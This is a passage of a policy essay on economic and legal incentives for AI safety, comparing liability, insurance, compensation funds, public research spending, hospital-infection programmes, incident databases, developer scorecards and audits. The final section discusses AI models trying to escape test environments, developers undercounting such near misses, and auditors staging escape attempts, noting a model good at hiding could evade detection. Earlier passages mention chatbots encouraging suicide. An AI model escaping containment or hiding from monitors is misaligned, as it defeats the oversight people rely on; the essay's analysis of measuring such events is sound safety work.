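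Those agencies also have information that individual parents lack. The 1986 Act required a national system for reporting adverse events (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). In 1999, reports to that system helped reveal that a new rotavirus vaccine could cause bowel obstruction, and its maker withdrew it. During the 1990s, the United States replaced the old whooping cough vaccine with one that has fewer side effects but whose protection fades sooner.

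These examples show that safety can improve without the threat of lawsuits, but not whether it would have improved faster with that threat. Unlike vaccines, AI models don't go through large trials or need government approval before sale, so protecting their developers from lawsuits would remove one of the few pressures on them to make the models safe.

### Losses too large for a company to pay

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of damage just like one that causes $30,000. Likewise, a developer with assets of $400 billion will treat a $5 trillion catastrophe like a $400 billion one.

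Such a developer's share of the loss, *s* in the decision condition used earlier for AI laboratories, cannot exceed 8%. A precaution that lowered the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point would avoid an expected loss of $50 billion but save the developer only $4 billion. A precaution that reduced the loss from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save the developer nothing.

How much this weakens liability depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence works better when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company, because taking more care improves its chance of avoiding liability altogether.

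In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage. The table adds the expected losses, in millions of dollars.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss to society | Cost plus developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
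| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive measures would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic ones. Under negligence, if a court treats the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer will adopt them, because it then pays $50 million instead of $60 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive measures, the developer will do better to stick with the basic ones and risk bankruptcy.

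The developer would need more than $30 billion in assets to choose the comprehensive measures under a negligence rule, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Shavell proved more generally that companies begin to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence. The advantage of negligence is fairly small here, and it depends on a court knowing what proper care is.

### Harm that nobody can trace

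Liability also fails when nobody can identify who caused the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from the injurer's inability to pay, because the two can call for different remedies.

A court may know which chatbot a person used but be unable to tell whether it made that person ill. In the earlier example, 500,000 of the 5.5 million yearly cases of depression among heavy users would not have happened without the chatbot. If nothing distinguishes those cases from the others, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular case is about 9%. Civil courts generally require proof that the product more likely than not caused the harm, so every claim would fail and the developer would pay nothing.

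A court could instead make the developer pay 9% of the loss in each case. The developer would then pay the correct total, although 10 out of every 11 people paid would have become depressed anyway. Both this approach and an official list of AI injuries, like the one for vaccines, would need a reliable estimate of that percentage, which nobody yet has.

### Three ways to repair liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. He reasons that a developer should pay for the risk while it still can, because compensation might be impossible after a catastrophe.

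Suppose a developer with $400 billion causes a $5 trillion catastrophe, leaving $4.6 trillion unpaid. If a related kind of smaller accident happens 1,000 times as often, a court could spread that amount over the accidents by adding $4.6 billion to the damages for each. But if the accidents were only five times as common, the extra damages would be $920 billion each, which the developer could not pay either. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the proposal deters only catastrophes that have more frequent small incidents associated with them.

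Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and American law limits punitive damages in ways that would probably take legislation to change. The proposal could make developers more secretive. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits already discourages companies from testing for dangers and disclosing what they find, because the results can become evidence against them. A developer that expected to pay billions for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it.

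Another proposal is compulsory insurance. In a Berkman Klein Center talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil suggests requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Companies have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that other people would otherwise bear.

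Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that requiring companies to carry liability insurance tends to make them more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if they can't. An insurer could check whether an outside auditor had tested an AI model, but would find it harder to tell whether staff took warnings seriously.

The market for AI insurance is at an early stage, and no insurer could cover a $5 trillion loss. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London have covered businesses against losses from faulty chatbots since 2025. Others have been trying to limit their exposure, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business policies. One reason is that insurers prefer risks that affect their customers separately, and a fault in a widely used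 model could produce thousands of claims at once.

A compensation fund avoids some of these difficulties. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite an American hazardous waste law that lets a fund pay when the polluter is bankrupt or cannot be found. If AI companies paid $0.75 a year for each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a fund would receive $600 million a year, enough for about 1,600 awards the size of the average vaccine award. Charging more for chatbots that did worse in independent tests would give developers an incentive to improve them, which the flat vaccine tax does not give vaccine makers.

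Such a fund would not have to protect developers from lawsuits. Congress protected vaccine makers because they were leaving the market, but AI developers are expanding rapidly. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report that large American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. The emergency vaccine programme has found only 2% of decided claims eligible, which suggests that people could lose the right to sue and get little in return.

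Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much liability can achieve. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability addresses the main problem directly by making developers bear the risks they create. Ramakrishnan thinks the country urgently needs regulation before harm occurs. Ramakrishnan's view seems more convincing for diffuse harms and the largest catastrophes, because developers are least likely to pay for those. Liability is more promising for serious harm to an identifiable person.

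### The chatbot lawsuits

Several families have brought claims of that kind. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and several others without disclosing the terms.

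The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week so it could release a model a day before Google released a product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on mental health, and had taken reasonable steps to make it safe. Other families filed similar suits that November, and in December an estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft over a killing.

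Chat records make these cases much easier to prove than a slight rise in depression, because a jury can read what the chatbot wrote. The jury would still have to decide whether the person would have died without the chatbot. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something as plainly wrong as encouraging suicide, courts should let a jury infer that the developer was negligent. Families would then not have to prove exactly which precaution the company neglected.

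The suits may also affect developers even without damages. Lawyers can obtain internal documents, and some studies that Ramakrishnan cites found that reputational harm deterred companies more than financial losses did. Confidential settlements reduce this benefit. They compensate families sooner, but other users learn less about what went wrong.

### What governments should spend

Governments can also pay directly for safety research that companies don't fund, as they pay for vaccines. Jones uses a model to estimate how much the United States should spend.

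In the main case of Jones's model, there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Each life is worth $10 million, and future generations are given no weight. On these assumptions, Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

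However, the main result does not seem to follow from its assumptions. On Jones's figures, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. The recommended programme would cost about $134,000 a person over ten years, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of income but the cost as a share of income over ten years, which makes the spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is.

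With that corrected, the main case would justify no spending. To justify any, the risk would have to be about two and a half times as high, or the spending about two and a half times as effective. Counting one future generation would also be enough, since Jones estimates that this would triple the value at stake. The simulations use the same method, so their averages are probably too high as well. The benchmark of 1% of GDP, which earlier seemed to show that society spends far too little, therefore depends on assumptions more favorable to spending than those in Jones's main case.

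Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised different objections in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Surveys of AI researchers may estimate the danger poorly, because answers depend on how the questions are worded. It is also unclear what the money would buy, and many proposals for making AI safer would also change how fast companies develop it. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change, a threat whose course is easier to predict, at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

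Public spending on AI safety is tiny by comparison. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the government's AI safety institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's equivalent had about £66 million a year in 2025. These figures understate the total because other agencies also fund relevant research, but 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

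That is probably true even though the model overstates the case. A programme of $7 billion a year for ten years would cost about $206 for each American. At $10 million a life, it would be worth the money if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by about 0.002 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.998%. Nobody can measure such a small change, but it is a small improvement to expect from a research field that has received so little public money.

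Jones suggests paying for safety research with a tax on the chips used for AI. A 1% charge on the $700 billion that technology companies are spending this year would raise the whole $7 billion. Like the tax on vaccine doses, it would apply equally to every competitor.

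## Hospital infections: measuring, publishing and paying for prevention

Public money can pay for safety research, but somebody still has to use the results. In the early 2000s, researchers knew how to prevent many of the bloodstream infections that patients caught in American intensive care units, but hospitals did not reliably use those methods. A hospital, like an AI developer, pays for precautions, and when they work, nothing happens. Attempts to make hospitals more careful have included measuring infections, publishing the rates and cutting their payments, and all three have counterparts in AI.

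The infections come from central lines, tubes that doctors run into a large vein near the heart to deliver drugs and fluids. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units (ICUs), with up to 28,000 deaths.

Rose's paradox appears here too. In the typical Michigan unit, patients caught 2.7 infections for every 1,000 days with a central line. At that rate, a patient who had a line for five days had about a 1.4% risk of infection. Cutting that risk by two-thirds would prevent an infection in about 1 patient in 110, so a doctor who skipped a precaution would usually see nothing go wrong.

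### The Michigan programme

In 2004 ICUs across Michigan began a programme built on five practices. Staff washed their hands, cleaned the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, used full protective clothing and sterile drapes, avoided placing lines in the groin where possible, and removed lines that patients no longer needed.

None of this was new, so the programme focused on getting people to do it. Each unit put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist when inserting a line. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals had it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 56 stocked it somewhere in the hospital.

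Infection-control staff, who were independent of the ICUs, counted infections using a national definition. They divided the count by the number of catheter-days. A catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. ICU teams saw their infection counts every month and their rates every quarter.

| Period | Median infections per 1,000 catheter-days | Mean | Adjusted rate compared with baseline |
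|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| First 3 months after | 0 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| 16–18 months after | 0 | 1.4 | 0.34 |

A median of zero means at least half the units had no infections in that quarter. The last column is a better guide to the overall change, a fall of 66%.

No single unit could have learned this from its own experience, but pooling 103 units made the trend visible. The typical unit had two infections in the quarter before it started. If its true average stayed at two, it would by chance have no infections in about one quarter out of seven, and four or more about as often.

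Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they started it immediately. The fall in infections was at least as large in the units with complete records. More seriously, the study had no comparison group, because every team wanted to start and to choose its own date. Pronovost and colleagues also did not observe how often staff followed the five practices, and the units were making other safety changes at the same time.

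### England's attempt to repeat it

England tried the programme in more than 200 ICUs between 2009 and 2011, under the name *Matching Michigan*. Units joined in four groups at different times, so those still waiting to join served as a comparison. The first group started with a mean of 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and the final rate across adult units was 1.48, close to Michigan's.

But the units still waiting to join the programme improved just as fast, so Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, could not attribute the fall to the programme. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same pace.

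Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 ICUs to find out why (*Explaining Matching Michigan*, 2013). The health department had promoted much the same practices since 2007, and many staff thought they had already solved the problem. Of the 17 participating units the researchers visited, one transformed its practices because of the programme, five built on existing work and 11 changed little.

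In the transformed unit, staff were shocked to discover how high their infection rate was. Elsewhere, some staff dismissed a high rate as bad data, and others took a low rate as proof that they didn't need to change, even when nobody had counted carefully. English units had each chosen how to collect their infection figures. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, detection and reporting varied substantially, which led to a standard national system.

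The five practices may still work despite the English result. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals that used the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend. Such a programme probably helps most where few people already follow the practices. An AI developer that improves after an audit or a bad grade might likewise have improved anyway.

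### When Medicare stopped paying

Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, used to pay hospitals more for some patients who suffered preventable complications. The hospital's share of the avoided loss (*s* in the decision condition used earlier for AI developers) could therefore be very small or negative. According to *Chief nursing officers' perspectives on Medicare's hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*, Medicare stopped the extra payment for eight types of preventable harm in October 2008 and expanded the list to ten the next year. The list included infections from central lines and urinary catheters.

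*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) compared infection trends in 398 hospitals or hospital systems before and after the change. It used pneumonia in patients on ventilators as a comparison because the new rule did not cover it. All three infections had been declining for years, and none declined significantly faster after the change, so the policy had no measurable effect.

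One reason is that hospitals lost very little money. Suppose Medicare pays $20,000 for a stay and $28,000 if the patient has any major complication. The hospital receives $28,000 for a patient who already has kidney failure, with or without an infection, so it loses nothing when Medicare refuses to count the infection. *Effect of Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired, Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection* (Meddings et al., 2012) found that the rule for those infections reduced payment for only 25 of 781,343 hospital stays in Michigan in 2009.

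Kawai and colleagues (2015) found that hospitals billed for fewer of the two catheter infections immediately after the rule began, but warned that this might reflect changes in coding. Lee and colleagues, who used infection-control records instead of bills, found no such drop. Anyone who judged the policy by the bills alone could have called it a success.

Medicare then introduced a larger penalty. Since October 2014, the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for hospital-acquired conditions have lost 1% of their Medicare payments. *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program* (Sankaran et al., 2019) compared hospitals on either side of the cut-off and found no significant improvement in these conditions, readmissions or deaths among those penalised. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the threat of a penalty, which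 may have made all hospitals more careful.

The penalty also depends on rank, so a quarter of hospitals would still pay it even if every hospital halved its infections. A hospital near the cut-off can cross it by luck, for the same reason that an ICU with an average of two infections sometimes has none. Britain's levy on sugary drinks gave companies a clearer target because its thresholds were fixed.

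Financial penalties can also draw attention away from harms they do not cover. Giuliano and Baker (2022), in *Patient safety and quality care*, report that pneumonia in patients who are not on ventilators is the most common infection caught in American hospitals, and that most hospitals do not actively prevent it. The penalty programme does not cover this type of pneumonia.

### Publishing infection rates

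Many American states made hospitals report their infection rates, and Medicare began to publish rates for individual hospitals. The evidence for public reporting is somewhat better than the evidence for the payment rules. *Impact of State Reporting Laws on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection Rates in U.S. Adult Intensive Care Units* (Liu et al., 2017) found rates about a third lower in states with reporting laws, after allowing for the national trend. The difference appeared about six months before the laws took effect. Hospitals may have been preparing for publication, or those states may already have been doing more to prevent infections.

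A hospital can also lower its published rate by finding fewer infections. When Connecticut's health department checked hospital records from the first months of compulsory reporting, it found that hospitals had reported fewer than half of the central-line infections (Backman et al., 2010). Many of the omissions were probably honest mistakes, since applying the definition takes some judgement. But without such checks, a hospital that finds all its infections can look worse than a careless one.

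Even an accurate rate measures only part of a hospital's safety. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* found that a hospital's rate of these conditions was a poor guide to whether its injured patients survived.

Measurement can still make successful prevention visible to the people who do it. A health worker quoted in *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions on the Prevention and Management* said that with feedback on infections, "suddenly the problem is made visible". A unit that records a year without an infection has a result it can point to.

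### What made infections easier to tackle

Infections can be counted, their cause is well understood, and counting them per catheter-day allows a large unit to be compared with a small one. The remedies are also cheap and work quickly. A unit can put soap and disinfectant on a cart within a week and see the effect within months. The time it saves on treating infections can then go to further prevention, the reverse of the cycle that Repenning and Sterman found in factories.

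This depended on people and money already in place. Congress had funded the national system that defined the infections, and hospitals employed staff to count them. Pronovost and colleagues noted that most other patient-safety problems had nothing similar.

Chatbot flattery has some of these advantages, since a developer can count flattering answers and divide by the number of conversations. But developers do not share a definition of flattery, and a flattering answer may do no harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* looked at which of nine safety and responsibility tests developers had reported for seven leading models. It found results on more than two of the tests for only one model, Claude Opus 4.5. The developers test their models in other ways, but outsiders cannot easily compare the results.

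### Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Human editors check each submission. Like similar databases, it relies largely on the press, and it covers places with English-language news more fully than others. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that searches news in several languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

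The increase from 233 to 362 does not show that AI became 55% more dangerous, because

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share recorded.

If use grew by 30% and the share of incidents that reached the database grew by 20%, the number of recorded incidents would rise by 56% even if each use were no more dangerous. AI use grew quickly in this period, as Booth (2026) notes in *Time*, and journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures. If they lost interest, the count could fall while the harm increased.

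England's hospitals sent 66,931 incident reports to a new national system from 2003 to 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* The number rose largely because more hospitals were using the system and staff were reporting more, not because hospitals had become that much more dangerous.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. Both times, 8% said yes, but the share of those organisations reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These results depend on what each organisation noticed and was willing to admit.

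Publicity about an incident can change what a developer does. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and produced antisemitic abuse after an update relaxed its filters. After an outcry from users and journalists, xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. The outcry would have happened without an incident database. A database is more useful for finding patterns afterwards, such as the same kind of failure in several companies' products.

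Laws that require incident reporting could produce better records, because they cover events that never make the news. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported under SB 53, but without the companies' names, so readers won't be able to compare developers as patients can compare hospitals. These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they change how developers behave.

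### Grading developers

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June. It used 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged the grades.

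| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Current harms, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from AI that is at least as capable as people. *Fortune* (2025) reported that the grades in this area were also all Ds and Fs in the previous edition.

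The grades rest mostly on what companies publish. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A low grade may therefore reflect poor disclosure, as with the scores for the 2023 White House commitments. Companies can also earn credit by completing the Institute's survey, as five of the nine did, or by endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but neither measures harm.

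Low-salience harm is especially hard to grade. The "current harms" area relies largely on test scores and known incidents, which the Institute says probably understate problems such as psychosis, self-harm and people's loss of independent judgement.

So far the index provides little evidence that grades improve conduct. Among the eight companies in both editions, one grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. The new edition added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean worse behaviour. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework. But several developers expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, so the law may have prompted the change.

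In the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments have not yet replaced. A poor grade may harm a developer less than a pause would.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, another scorecard, grades what AI developers disclose. Its average score also rose and then fell, from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The questions and the companies changed in the 2025 edition, which may explain part of the fall.

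### Auditors and buyers

An outside auditor can check what the people compiling a scorecard have to take on trust. Depending on its access, the auditor might test a model before release, read records of past incidents or check whether monitoring works. An audit can directly change a developer's conduct if the auditor finds a fault and the developer repairs it. The clearest evidence of this would be a report that describes both the fault and the repair. The index's indicators on outside testing cover who had access to a model and how independent they were, so a good score on them does not show that the developer fixed anything.

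Independence matters because developers often choose and pay their own evaluators. The Institute therefore asks about these financial ties in its latest survey. The infection-control staff in Michigan also worked for the hospitals they checked, but they did not answer to the ICUs and followed a national definition. AI auditors have no equally settled definition of a failure, and the White House accord does not require them to publish.

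Somebody also needs to act on an auditor's findings. The index's reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without executives' agreement.

Large customers could add financial pressure by refusing to buy unless a developer meets a safety standard. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $20 million by taking a precaution that greatly benefited society. A customer that brings the developer $40 million in profit could make the precaution worth taking financially by threatening to leave. Threatening to withhold 1% of a $100 million contract would not be enough, because the developer would lose only $1 million.

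Buyers need something they can check, and one candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 36% of respondents said it influenced their practices. Outside certifiers can check whether a company follows the standard, but they examine its procedures, and good procedures do not guarantee a low rate of harm.

Buyers do not always want more caution. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved between 2024 and 2026 from banning military uses to seeking defence work. That suggests a large customer can influence developers, and that its demands matter as much as its spending.

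### When there is no rate to measure

None of these methods can measure the frequency of an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose six developers each operate advanced models for four years without one, for a total of 24 developer-years. Even if the true risk were 12% per developer per year, they would have about a 5% chance of such a clean record. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 developer-years, or five centuries for six developers, and their models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout. The Michigan study, by contrast, covered 375,757 catheter-days.

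Near misses are more common, so auditors could count those instead. Examples include a model trying to escape its test environment, or succeeding without causing a catastrophe, as in the Hugging Face breach. But unlike the infections that staff counted in Michigan, near misses are not the harm itself, and nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe. The ratio could also change as models become more capable.

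Near misses are also easy to undercount. A developer can look for them less often or classify an escape as a harmless software fault, much as a hospital can record an infection as one the patient already had. A regulator that fined developers for each near miss would penalise those with the best monitoring.

One partial solution is for an auditor to stage escape attempts and measure what share the developer detects. Suppose a developer catches 50 real attempts and half of the staged ones in the first year, then 90 real attempts and three-quarters of the staged ones in the second. The number of real attempts caught rises by 80%, but the estimated total rises by only 20%, from 100 to 120.

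The estimate is reliable only if staged attempts are about as hard to detect as real ones, and a model good at hiding could make the estimate far too low. Still, the auditor can repeat the test as often as needed, and a developer gains nothing by looking less carefully. A regulator or customer that wanted to tie money to near misses would therefore do better to reward developers for catching a large share of staged attempts than for reporting few near misses.
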